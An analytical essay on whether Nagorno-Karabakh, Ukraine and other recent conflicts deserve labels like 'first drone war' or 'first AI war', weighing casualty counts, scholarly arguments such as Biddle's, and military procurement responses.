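If "first drone war" means the first war in which drones were used, the label is wrong by about half a century. The US Air Force flew more than 3,000 missions with unmanned jets during the Vietnam War, mostly to take photographs. In 1982 Israel sent drones over Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon. The batteries gave away their positions by firing at the drones, according to the Armenian magazine EVN Report. American crews began firing missiles from the Predator, a slow propeller-driven drone, in Afghanistan in 2001.

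Libya has been the site of two earlier "drone wars". Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, political scientists who published a long study of drones in the journal International Security in 2022, think NATO's campaign there in 2011 was probably "the first real drone war". In the civil war that followed, the two sides carried out more than 1,040 recorded drone strikes between April and November 2019, and the UN's envoy spoke of "the largest drone war in the world". (UN investigators later reported that one drone there may have attacked fighters without an operator's order.)

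Rubin's narrower version holds up better. Turkey had used drones heavily against the Syrian army in Idlib province early in 2020, but the Syrians, by Hecht's account, recovered within two days and counter-attacked, whereas Armenian forces never recovered.

### The 44-day war

Nagorno-Karabakh lies inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders, but most of its people were Armenians. When the Soviet Union broke up, Armenian forces won a war for the region, and by 1994 they also held the Azerbaijani districts around it. Azerbaijan then grew rich on oil and gas. The two countries each spent about $150 million on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million.

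Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. Its first assaults failed to break the Armenian lines, and its advance in the mountainous north soon stalled. It did better in the more open south, where its army reached the border town of Zangilan on 20 October and then turned north towards Shusha (Anglim, *Azerbaijan's Victory*, 2021), which overlooks the only main road between Armenia and Karabakh's capital. Azerbaijani special forces took Shusha in early November, and Armenia accepted a ceasefire brokered by Russia. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Azerbaijan regained about a third of Nagorno-Karabakh and most of the surrounding territory. In September 2023 it took the rest in about a day, and nearly all the Armenian inhabitants fled.

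### Bait, radar and strike

Azerbaijan began by attacking the Armenian air defences. It had fitted remote controls to about sixty Antonov An-2s, Soviet biplanes often used for spraying crops, and flew some of them towards the front. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track them. A radar has to send out a signal to find anything, and anyone who detects the signal can locate the radar.

Azerbaijan then attacked the radars and launchers, often with loitering munitions, expendable drones that circle until they find a target and crash into it. The Israeli-made Harop can home in on a radar's signal, or an operator can choose its target through a camera. The Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven drone with a 12-metre wingspan, watched from higher up and could drop small laser-guided bombs or send a target's position to the artillery. Turkish equipment reportedly jammed many of the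 radars that were still working.

Armenia had plenty of air defence systems, mostly of Soviet design, but few could deal with drones. According to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, Azerbaijan's TB2 drones flew too high for the older short-range missiles. The long-range S-300 could reach them, but it was designed to find larger and faster aircraft. Only the newer Tor system was a serious threat, and Hecht thinks Armenia had just six of them. An Azerbaijani drone watched one Tor from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna and drove into a garage, where several loitering munitions struck it. The batteries also could not share radar data, so each one fought more or less alone.

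Once the defences were weak, the drones moved on to artillery, reserves and supply lorries, which had only a few mountain roads to use. Drones destroyed nearly twice as many artillery pieces as tanks and other armoured vehicles, and most of the strikes fell behind the front line. On 1 October they caught an armoured force gathering for a counter-attack. Armenia's four Su-30 fighters, recently bought from Russia, could easily have shot down a TB2, but Armenia never used them. *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, Whelan's article in the Royal Air Force's journal, attributes this partly to the Turkish F-16 fighters parked in plain view on Azerbaijani airfields.

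Armenia had warning of the drone threat, because Azerbaijan had used Harops against Armenian forces in a four-day clash in April 2016. After another skirmish in July 2020, an Armenian general boasted that his army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli-made drones within days. That success may have misled the army, because Azerbaijan had only just received its TB2s, which could hit a target without flying close to it. A Russian jamming system, Polye-21, disrupted the drones later in the war, but only for four days.

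### Counting the tanks

Published counts of Armenian tank losses differ mainly because they cover different dates and different kinds of loss. An article in Asia Times says Azerbaijan "took out" 241 tanks but gives no source. Oryx (2020), a group of volunteers, counts only losses confirmed by a photograph or video. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) reported that Oryx's list stood at 177 Armenian tanks and 26 Azerbaijani ones on 2 November, and warned readers to treat the numbers cautiously. The list later grew to 255 Armenian tanks, of which Azerbaijan had destroyed 146, damaged 6 and captured 103. So 241 is plausible as a total of tanks lost, but it is far more than the number shown to have been destroyed.

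Oryx also recorded the weapon used wherever it could. Its individual entries for destroyed tanks add up to 144, slightly fewer than the total in the heading.

| Weapon | Tanks destroyed | Where the film comes from |
|---|---|---|
| TB2 drone | 85 (two shared with another weapon) | The drone's own camera |
| Loitering munition | 13 | The munition's camera or a drone watching it |
| Spike anti-tank missile | 23 | A camera in the missile's nose |
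| Unknown | 23 | Mostly pictures taken afterwards |

Drones account for 98 of the 121 tank losses with a known cause, or about four in five. But every weapon Oryx names as the sole cause of a loss carries a camera, while artillery shells, mines and tank guns do not. Oryx credits no losses to mines or other tanks, and only one partly to artillery. That is hard to believe, since both sides fired a lot of artillery during the six-week war. Artillery, mines and tank guns probably destroyed some of the 23 tanks whose cause of loss is unknown, as well as others that nobody photographed. The same bias makes Azerbaijan's losses look smaller than they were, because the Armenians had few drones to film them.

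Counts based on released footage also miss some drone strikes. Azerbaijan may not have released all its film, and drones probably hit most of the lorries destroyed far behind the front, whether or not anyone filmed the strikes.

Hecht tried to estimate how much equipment drones destroyed. Ilham Aliyev, Azerbaijan's president, published a list of destroyed equipment after the war. Photographs confirm nearly 60 per cent of the losses he claimed, and drones destroyed 75 per cent of the photographed items, or 563. That is about 13 a day over 44 days. If drones also destroyed 75 per cent of the items that nobody photographed, the rate was about 22 a day. The second figure is probably too high, because a target without a photograph is more likely to have been hit by a weapon without a camera. It also relies on Aliyev's list, and his government's numbers were unreliable. On 9 October the defence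 ministry lowered its running totals of destroyed armoured vehicles from 275 to 232 and of destroyed air defence systems from 61 to 27.

Armenian claims were worse. Armenia said it had shot down 264 drones, while Oryx could confirm 26, only two of them TB2s.

### Hiders and finders

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, by Calcara and colleagues, extends the work of Stephen Biddle, who attributed low coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War to skill and technology together. Biddle argued that modern firepower kills any army that exposes itself, so soldiers survive by using cover, spreading out and coordinating their weapons. Calcara and colleagues think something similar has been true of air warfare since the 1960s, when radar and guided missiles made it deadly for anyone the enemy could find. Each side tries to find the other while staying hidden. An aircraft stands out against an empty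 sky, while a missile launcher can hide among trees or buildings until its crew turns on the radar. Success depends on decoys, jamming, communications and trained people, whether or not the aircraft has a pilot on board. Calcara and colleagues therefore expected drones to do well against poor defences and badly against good ones.

They tested this against three claims that enthusiasts make for drones, using the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

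Earlier fighting in Libya and Syria is evidence against the first claim, that drones favour the attacker because air defences cannot stop them. In Libya, the government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020, mostly to its enemy's better missiles. It began to do better only after Turkey sent it air defences, jammers and skilled crews. In Idlib, Turkey found Syrian soldiers by tracking their phones, and lost much of its advantage when they stopped using them. Azerbaijan succeeded with some of the same drone models because Armenia's equipment was old and its crews were poorly trained.

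Evidence from the three wars counts against the second claim, that cheap drones make weak states and armed groups a match for strong ones. If the claim were true, the weaker side should turn to drones, especially when it is losing. Armenia instead fired ballistic missiles at Azerbaijani cities, while Azerbaijan, which had three times Armenia's defence budget, flew most of the drones. Groups close to collapse in Syria did not turn to drones either. Foreign companies had built nearly all the important drones in these wars, and foreign crews often flew them.

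The third is that long-range strikes will make close combat unnecessary. The battle for Shusha is their best evidence against it. About 400 Azerbaijani soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines and climbed cliffs to reach the town. Fog kept the drones away, so some 2,000 defenders could use their tanks freely. The attackers fought them in the streets with portable rockets and artillery support.

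Calcara and colleagues concluded that none of the three claims holds. They are most persuasive about wars like Libya's, where the same drones did better or worse as the defences changed. Their account of Karabakh is less satisfying. They had said that if drones favoured the attacker, they should systematically destroy air defences, and Azerbaijan's drones did. Armenian weakness is a good explanation, but it is easy to call a side unskilled after it has lost, so a measure of skill taken before the fighting would make the theory easier to test.

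Whether drones had a levelling effect depends on the comparison. Calcara and colleagues compare the two sides in each war, while Hecht compares a state with its own past. Azerbaijan could not afford a strong air force, and drones gave it much of what one would have provided. Both are right, and Hecht's comparison matters more to a small country deciding what to buy. Few people made the third claim about this war. Even Rubin described ground forces moving in to take the important terrain.

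They also say that their evidence is not definitive and covers only the large drones then in use. The small, cheap drones that soon became common in the war in Ukraine were a different kind of weapon.

### Would Azerbaijan have won without them?

Those who credit drones most strongly point to the speed of the Armenian losses and the fear that drones caused. A former Armenian commander said that Armenian forces lost half their air defences and 40 per cent of their artillery on the first morning. Browne's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war* describes film of a crew abandoning an undamaged tank and running for the trees. Drones may therefore deserve credit for some of the 103 captured tanks, even without hitting them.

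The closest comparison is the clash of 2016, when the same two sides fought over much the same ground and Azerbaijan had some loitering munitions but no TB2s. It gained a few hectares, and several hundred people died. But that fighting lasted four days and involved much smaller forces. More importantly, Turkey's other help grew at the same time as the drone fleet, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. In August 2020 up to 11,000 Turkish troops took part in an exercise in Azerbaijan. Turkey also supplied jammers and advisers, probably some of the TB2 crews, and Syrian mercenaries for the ground assaults.

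The ground war was hard even with drones overhead. Azerbaijan admitted to at least 2,900 dead, and the Armenian side had almost 4,000 dead and missing. One would not expect these losses if drones had done most of the fighting.

Michael Kofman, an American analyst of the Russian military, called the drones "evolution more so than a revolution". In *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, Kofman (2020) drew the old lesson that air power devastates a large ground force with poor air defences. He thought Armenia would probably have lost however it had fought, though it could have done much better. He acknowledged overestimating how much the mountains would help the defenders. He worried most that cheap drones were spreading faster than the means of stopping them.

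CSIS also warned against exaggerating what drones could do, and recommended that armies relearn how to hide and spread out. Hecht and Kofman doubt how much that would help. Much of the terrain was bare, the drones' cameras found vehicles under nets and in small woods, and an army that stays hidden cannot bring up reinforcements. The war could not show whether hiding and spreading out would have worked, because the footage shows many Armenian soldiers standing in groups in the open. Hecht proposes air defence that travels with each unit, though its radars would keep giving away the unit's position.

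Hecht argues that a well-run air force of ordinary aircraft would have done at least as well. By Edgerton's standard, though, the drones should be compared with what Azerbaijan would have used instead, which was artillery and a small fleet of Soviet-designed jets and helicopters. Armenia had bought its air defences to shoot down such aircraft. Without drones, Azerbaijan would probably still have taken some territory, given its money and its ally, but such a complete victory in six weeks seems unlikely. The case that drones were decisive is therefore much stronger than the case for the internet in Kosovo or hacking in Georgia.

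### What governments bought

Azerbaijan's films were also good advertising for Turkey's TB2 drone. By Whelan's count, Poland, Morocco, Ethiopia, Niger, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan had all bought it or agreed to buy it after the war. Ukraine, which had first ordered it in 2019, arranged to build it under licence.

Price was a large part of the Turkish drone's appeal. Poland's contract, signed in May 2021, came to $67 million for a set of six with ground stations, weapons and training, or about $11 million per drone. A month earlier the United States had approved the sale of twelve larger MQ-9B drones to Australia for $1.6 billion, or more than $130 million each. The packages differed, and the American drone flies much further and carries more. But many governments could afford only the Turkish one, and American export policy had long kept armed drones from most buyers. Some of these governments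 would probably have bought the Turkish drone even without the war in Karabakh, since Turkey had already shown in Libya and Syria what the drone could do.

Few of the drone buyers could recreate the conditions of 2020. Poland's most likely enemy was Russia, whose air defences were far denser than Armenia's. Kofman and Anglim warned against assuming that drones would do as well against such defences.

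Western governments mostly argued about their own weaknesses. A German military research institute concluded that Germany's forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against an enemy equipped like Azerbaijan. In Britain the war became part of an argument over tanks. Bob Seely, a Conservative member of parliament, wrote that cheap Turkish drones had decimated expensive Armenian armour and changed the balance of power on the battlefield. Sir Richard Ottaway, a former chairman of the Commons foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to develop low-cost drones to supplement its costly American ones. Newspapers reported that the coming defence review would commit to cheap attack drones because of the war.

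In July 2020, ten weeks before the war, the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, called Turkey's drones "game changing". He was talking about Libya and Syria, though the remark is often quoted in this argument. Newspapers also reported that summer that ministers were considering giving up tanks altogether, so the war gave a vivid example to people who already wanted change.

In March 2021 the British government decided to upgrade 148 of its 227 Challenger 2 tanks and retire the rest. Saving money was at least as important a reason for the cut as drones were. The government's main order for armed drones that year was for more American-made Protectors, a version of the MQ-9B.

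## How drones changed the war in Ukraine

The war in Nagorno-Karabakh had been called the "first drone war" for little more than a year when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By 2024 people were calling the war in Ukraine the "first full-scale drone war", as Pettyjohn noted in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS. "Full-scale" refers to how widely drones are used, and the label is correct, since no earlier war involved nearly as many. It is harder to say whether drones have been decisive, partly because those of late 2026 have little in common with those of the first weeks.

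### From the TB2 to the FPV

Ukraine began the war with the Turkish TB2 drone, which Azerbaijan had used in Karabakh. In the first days its crews bombed Russian columns heading for Kyiv. Russian air defence crews had strict orders about when they could fire, to avoid hitting their own aircraft. In March the Russians organised their defences and shot down most of the TB2s. The drone's last major operation was the fight for Snake Island, in the Black Sea, in May and June 2022. This fits the conclusion of Calcara and colleagues that year that large drones do well only against poor defences.

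Small drones mattered more, at first mostly as spotters. Ukrainian soldiers flew Chinese-made quadcopters, the four-rotor drones that photographers buy, to find Russian vehicles up to ten kilometres away and correct artillery fire. In early 2024 Pettyjohn still thought this was the most important thing drones did in the war. She cites an estimate by RUSI, a London defence institute, that by the summer of 2022 Ukraine had lost 90 per cent of the drones it had used, and that a quadcopter survived three flights on average. Soldiers and volunteers bought more to replace the ones they lost.

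FPV drones spread in 2023. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and flies it, with an explosive charge attached, into a vehicle, a dugout or a person. Ukrainians adapted them from racing drones, and by June Russian troops were regularly using them too. Most FPVs fail. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's never reached their targets. The average number needed for one to arrive is

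drones per arrival = 1 ÷ share that arrive

which gives between 2.5 and 5. At $500 a drone, each arrival costs between $1,250 and $2,500. A tank may need several hits, but even so the total is a small fraction of the price of a modern anti-tank missile.

Jamming caused many of the failures, because an FPV pilot needs a radio link, which a jammer can block. Russia first mounted its jammers on lorries. During 2023 both sides built smaller ones, weighing between 1 and 30 kilograms, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute IFRI. Some engineers then replaced the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable, which unreels from the drone as it flies and carries the pilot's commands and the video. These drones cannot be jammed, give off no radio signal and can fly into buildings, but the cable makes them heavier, slower and harder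 to control.

Ukraine experimented with fibre-optic drones from 2022, but Russia expanded production faster from late 2024. Ukraine has since at least partly caught up. Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026) that fibre-optic models made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using in September 2026, up from about 20 per cent.

As jamming became less reliable, both sides relied more on physical defences. Soldiers hung nets over supply roads and fired at drones with small arms. Ukrainian pilots rammed Russian reconnaissance drones with FPVs, and Ukraine built faster interceptors for the long-range drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The German foundation KAS counted about 56,700 Russian air attacks in 2025, up from 13,300 in 2024, nearly all by long-range drones. Ukraine stopped 98 per cent of these drones in February 2025 and as few as 80 per cent in October,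 so the share getting through rose about tenfold.

In January 2026 Russian units began fitting drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. The terminals let pilots reach supply lines much further behind the front. SpaceX blocked Russian users on 1 February. The Institute for the Study of War, an American group that follows the fighting, concluded in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already weakening Russia's attacks on Ukrainian logistics.

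### Counting drones and casualties

The best available figures by year measure different things.

| Year | Drones produced | Losses that drones caused |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ukrainian capacity of about 5,000 a year (Irregular Warfare Center) | Under 10% of casualties (Kostiuk and colleagues) |
| 2023 | Tens of thousands of FPVs a month by volunteers on both sides (Pettyjohn) | No comparable estimate |
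| 2024 | Over 2 million Ukrainian FPVs (President Volodymyr Zelensky) | 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, as of early 2025 (Watling and Reynolds) |
| 2025 | Millions on the two sides together (Kostiuk and colleagues) | 70–80% of casualties (Kostiuk and colleagues) |
| 2026 | Projected Ukrainian capacity of 7 million (Irregular Warfare Center) | No comparable estimate |

The 2022 and 2026 production figures, from the Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, show what factories could make if someone paid them to. Kostiuk and colleagues say Ukraine's government can afford only about a third of what the country's whole arms industry could produce. Kasapoğlu (2026) warns in *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine's Drone Campaign* that production also depends on Chinese motors, sensors and battery cells.

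The best-known claim is that drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and 70 or 80 per cent in 2025. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) repeated it and credited the French institute. Kostiuk and colleagues' source for the figures is an interview with one Ukrainian captain who commands a drone platoon. Elsewhere they cite the same interview for a different claim, that drones lead 70 to 80 per cent of combat in selected sectors. The captain may well be right, but a platoon commander sees a short stretch of the front and is unlikely to have casualty statistics for both armies.

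Watling and Reynolds did fieldwork with Ukrainian units, which is a better basis, but their figure covers equipment and includes vehicles that were only damaged. Much of the Ukrainian data also has the camera bias that affected the counts from Karabakh, and Ukraine adds to it by rewarding drone units for filmed hits with points they exchange for new equipment. If a mine stops a vehicle and an FPV then burns it, the FPV's pilot has the video, so the drone may get the credit. The size of the error is known only for guns. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as the public claims suggested, because crews recovered and repaired many that had only been damaged.

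A rough calculation suggests that the high figures are at least possible. If 20 to 40 per cent of the 2 million FPVs Ukraine made in 2024 reached a target, that is 400,000 to 800,000 drones. Ukraine claimed to have killed or wounded about 430,000 Russians that year, according to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site. But many FPVs hit vehicles and dugouts, and some were still in storage at the end of the year.

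The other check is the share of casualties who die. By the same site's figures, this rose among Russian soldiers from 25 per cent in 2022 to 44 per cent in 2025. The site attributes much of the rise to FPVs, whose pilots can follow a wounded man and strike again. But Russia's neglect of its wounded could explain part of it, and the totals come from Ukraine's General Staff and are higher than open-source counts. Drones probably caused most casualties by 2025, but nobody has established their share to within ten percentage points.

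### Biddle's case, and the evidence since 2023

In August 2023, during Ukraine's failed summer offensive, Stephen Biddle applied to this war the argument he had made about the 1991 Gulf War. He claimed that the equipment, though often new, had mostly not produced new results. According to a summary by his institute at Columbia University, SIWPS, he reasoned that how an army uses its technology usually matters more than the technology itself, and that both sides had already adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new weapons. They dug in, spread out, hid, and used artillery to suppress the enemy, as armies had learned to do by 1918. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he accepted that armies must keep adapting but thought the case for dramatic change was weak.

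Events up to then largely support him. In September 2022 Ukraine retook about 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv in ten days, because Russia had left a thin, demoralised force there. The next summer Ukraine attacked strong positions in the south and gained little. Biddle attributed the failure to Russia's conventional defence in depth, according to SIWPS's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*. Russia had laid overlapping minefields in front of several lines of trenches, with anti-tank guns and missiles hidden among the trees. Drones helped the defenders direct artillery, but the front had largely stopped moving before FPVs were available in large numbers. FPVs therefore cannot have caused the stalemate, though they may have prolonged it.

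The strongest claim that drones have changed the war is that they now make it "virtually impossible" to concentrate large forces near the front without the enemy detecting and attacking them, as Re: Russia puts it. Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the entire front in the first 24 days of August 2025. In May 2023 it had detected 470 on the southern part alone. Some of the drop must reflect Russia's earlier tank losses and better hiding, and Russia has since used more tanks in deliberate attacks. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters that his T-72 now stays under netting and works as artillery.

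Armies can still mass despite drones but, as Kasapoğlu writes, they risk destruction before they reach the fight. In August 2024, with drones already everywhere on the main front, Ukraine sent armoured columns into Russia's Kursk region and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres in about a week. Russia had defended the border thinly and had few drone teams there, and the Ukrainians jammed those they met. Over the following months Russia brought in its best drone units, which attacked the few roads that supplied the Ukrainians, and by the spring of 2025 Russia had retaken nearly all the territory.

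Watling's study is the best test of Biddle's argument because it describes how some Ukrainian units still attack successfully. He watched and interviewed several unusually successful units and found that they took one sector at a time over five to ten days.

Ukrainian forces start an assault by destroying Russian reconnaissance drones so that their own can map the defences. They then cut the sector off by cratering its roads and dropping mines on them from large drones. FPV and bomber drones attack the dugouts, and more FPVs circle overhead so that the defenders are afraid to move. The ground assault often begins at dawn or dusk, when thermal cameras work poorly because people and the ground are at similar temperatures. Jamming and rocket artillery suppress the defenders while tanks and armoured carriers bring up the infantry, who clear the trenches with grenades and dig new positions.

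Commanders told Watling that attacks like this lose about 5 per cent of the force in good terrain and 10 per cent in bad, while failed assaults that do not use the method lose up to 50 per cent. The figures come from two officers who developed the method, and he warns that the sample is small.

Biddle would expect much of this. The attackers use cover, suppression and several kinds of weapon at once, and training makes an enormous difference. Watling found that artillery was still fundamental, since it responds faster than drones, hits harder and works in bad weather. Armour was still useful too, as a properly modified vehicle can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. FPVs also have a shorter useful reach than their range suggests, because the enemy hunts their pilots and forces them back, and most kills happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions.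 Watling thinks Russia wasted opportunities by sending poorly trained infantry forward without support.

But these attacks are very small. An infantry section has seven soldiers, and in each group of three, one only watches the sky. Watling estimates that one company's attack needs a battalion of supporting troops. Other Ukrainian units used similar methods to counter-attack at Kupiansk and in the south in the winter of 2025–26. RUSI's *Four years of war in Ukraine* (2026) quotes an assessment that these were "very, very small tactical actions", and that Ukraine had yet to show it could repeat them on a broader front.

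Drones also weaken dispersal more than the other protections Biddle describes. Dispersal protects soldiers when using a weapon on one or two people would cost or reveal too much. An FPV costs a few hundred dollars, so a lone soldier is worth attacking. Russian troops now often advance in groups of two to five, wrapped in thermal sheets to hide their body heat. An article in Small Wars Journal found that Ukraine's reported drone kills stayed high from October to December, when this dispersal should have worked best. The article acknowledged that the data could not show why, because Ukraine may have had more drones and Russia may have attacked more often. Such evidence could count against Biddle if losses were recorded by group size.

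The evidence so far suggests that Biddle was right about why the front hardened in 2022 and 2023 and about what still protects soldiers. His judgement that new technology had made little net difference holds up less well for 2025 and 2026 than it did when he wrote it. Even the best-trained attackers can now take only a small sector at a time, except, it seems, on a lightly held front such as Kursk.

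### A static front and different armies

OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, estimates that Russia took between 4,300 and 4,800 square kilometres in the fourth year of the war, about 0.7 per cent of Ukraine. That is less than Ukraine retook around Kharkiv in ten days. Myre reported in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (October 2026) that the front had barely moved in four years. Most casualties happen in the "kill zone" around the front, a band 10 to 20 miles wide where drones attack nearly anything that moves.

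A weapon can be decisive by preventing a defeat. The fighting in eastern Ukraine from April to August 2022 may best show what the war would look like without mass drone strikes. Russia had a twelve-to-one advantage in artillery and slowly advanced by flattening whatever lay ahead. In early 2024, while American aid was stalled, Ukraine was again short of shells, and it was also short of infantry. Drones were the only effective weapon it could make in quantity itself. They probably saved it from losing much more territory, though with more shells it might have held without them. Officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told Watling that they use FPVs very inefficiently because they lack alternatives.

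The sceptical 2022 study by Calcara and colleagues has also held up worst on this point. They had reasoned that if drones helped the weaker side, that side should turn to them. Ukraine did, on a scale nobody had planned. But Russia copied most Ukrainian innovations within months and sometimes produced them in larger numbers, so Ukraine's advantage kept shrinking. The study's other main finding, that drones do not replace close combat, still holds because infantry have to occupy the ground.

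The balance moved towards Ukraine during 2026. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that 35,203 Russians had been killed or seriously wounded in April, and DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, recorded a Russian gain of 141 square kilometres that month, as the Kyiv Independent reported. That is about 250 casualties per square kilometre, compared with roughly 100 in 2025 by Re: Russia's estimate. Rob Lee, an American analyst of the Russian military, credited better use of drones and new ways of catching infiltrators. In June Watling wrote that Ukraine's gains had turned the tide, according to RUSI's *Russia Is Showing Signs of Weakness in Ukraine. So It Hits Harder* (2026). Russia was still fighting in the autumn. If drones decide the war, they will probably do it by killing Russian soldiers faster than Russia can recruit them.

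The evidence for lasting change within the two armies is much stronger. The chief doctor at a Kharkiv hospital that Reuters visited in early 2026 said that wounded soldiers took more than three days on average to reach treatment, because drones attack the vehicles sent to fetch them. Medics used to aim for an hour. Remote-controlled ground vehicles were no longer a novelty by then, and carried out more than 7,000 supply and evacuation missions in January. Ukraine has a separate drone branch of its armed forces and teaches drone flying in some secondary schools. These changes have lasted through several rounds of countermeasures. It is uncertain whether armies elsewhere will need them, because other wars have not happened yet or looked quite different.

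### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and bombed sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said that Pakistan had launched 300 to 400 in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Harops, the loitering munition that Azerbaijan had used against Armenian radars. Neither count has been independently confirmed. The BBC called it the first drone war between nuclear-armed neighbours, a safe claim because very few pairs of countries fit that description.

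Drones did little of the damage in the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On the first night Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losses without giving a number. On 10 May Indian missiles hit a string of Pakistani air bases, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire that day. The drones mainly tested air defences and got crews to switch on their radars. Both countries had working defences, and their armies were not trying to advance, so there was no crowded front for first-person-view (FPV) drones to patrol. The conflict was also too short for either side to adapt. It suggests that the effect of drones in Ukraine depends heavily on a long war along a fixed line. Even so, it persuaded India's army to form drone platoons in its infantry battalions.

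### What armed forces bought

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and cited Ukraine as evidence of what such systems could do. By the deadline in August 2025 the armed forces had received only hundreds.

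In June 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", which dealt mostly with flight rules and American manufacturing. In July the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to treat small drones more like ammunition than like aircraft, let officers in the field buy them directly, and called for every Army squad to have attack drones by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. He said this was partly because drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. The estimate was probably right, but neither side in Ukraine could use its air force freely, whereas the United States has planned for decades to control the air. In December the Pentagon announced a $1 billion programme to buy hundreds of thousands of attack drones over about two years, compared with the 2 million that Ukraine reported making in 2024.

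Britain promised £2 billion for drones in its June 2025 defence review. That September about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland, and NATO fighters shot some of them down with missiles that cost far more than the drones. The European Commission then proposed a shared network of sensors and interceptors along the EU's eastern border. At the same time, Poland was buying hundreds of American and South Korean tanks, which suggests its generals do not think drones have made tanks obsolete. Taiwan planned to buy about 50,000 drones by 2027, and South Korea's defence minister wanted to train half a million soldiers to fly them.

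Large drone stockpiles may be a poor way to apply the lesson of Ukraine, because radio-controlled FPVs stored in 2023 would have been vulnerable to jamming by 2025. Kostiuk and colleagues recommend factories that can expand quickly and change designs. They also recommend training pilots and engineers early, because that training can't be shortened once a war has begun.

### Copying one front

Several analysts worry that armies are preparing for a repeat of the war in Ukraine. Watling argues that NATO would send its best troops into a battle to retake ground, while most Ukrainian brigades are holding a line with tired and understrength units. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* argues that drones dominate in Ukraine because the lines have stayed fixed for years, which gave both sides time to cover every approach. When an attacker moves quickly, the defender cannot have thousands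 of FPVs waiting along every route. The first weeks of the Kursk offensive fit this argument, but the later fighting there contradicts it.

Earlier inventions are another reason for caution. Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites Biddle's 2004 list of inventions whose effect on war people overestimated at the time: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. Some of these eventually changed war a great deal, so the list is better evidence against hasty predictions than against the importance of the inventions.

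Others think the larger danger is complacency. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs. It criticises the head of Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, for dismissing Ukraine's drones in March 2026. His company sells tanks and shells, so he had a commercial reason to dismiss them, just as drone makers have a reason to announce the end of the tank. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has invested in military drones, have also argued that war has fundamentally changed. HKS Student Review's *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning Some of the Wrong Lessons* disputes that view.

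The two camps disagree less about Ukraine than about how much difference air power would make. Kostiuk and colleagues, who want NATO to take drones much more seriously, also say that small drones filled a gap left by two weak air forces and do not replace conventional air power. An alliance that controlled the air could bomb drone factories, depots and command posts. It would have more trouble hitting thousands of pilots in cellars a few kilometres from the front, each with a box of drones, which NATO has not had to try. Lee thinks tanks may yet recover their role, and told Reuters that armies were waiting for "the next technological breakthrough that will enable manoeuvring again".

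## Wars called the first AI war, 2020–2025

In most of the drone strikes described so far, one person chose the target and another steered the weapon. People who call a conflict the first AI war usually mean that software took over some of that work. At least five conflicts between 2020 and 2025 could be given that label: the civil war in Libya, Israel's campaigns in Gaza in 2021 and from 2023, the war in Ukraine, and the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran.

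### What "AI" covers in these claims

Four kinds of software go by the name, and they do different jobs.

Object-recognition programs learn from thousands of pictures that people have labelled, and can then mark similar things, such as lorries or people, in new pictures. This saves analysts from watching hours of empty drone video. A program can estimate that a shape is a lorry, but that estimate doesn't show who is driving it.

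Programs that recommend targets combine intercepted calls, satellite images, informants' reports and other records. They rank buildings or people by how closely they resemble known military targets, and a person decides whether to attack. The Igloo White computers did a simple version of this for lorries in Laos, using fixed formulas instead of learned patterns.

The pilot flies a drone within sight of the target and marks the target on the screen. Guidance software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into the target during the last seconds of flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. More autonomous versions search an area and pick a target without a pilot.

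Language models, the technology behind chatbots, transcribe, translate and summarise text. An intelligence officer can use one to summarise a thousand intercepted messages, but the summary may omit something important or include something nobody said.

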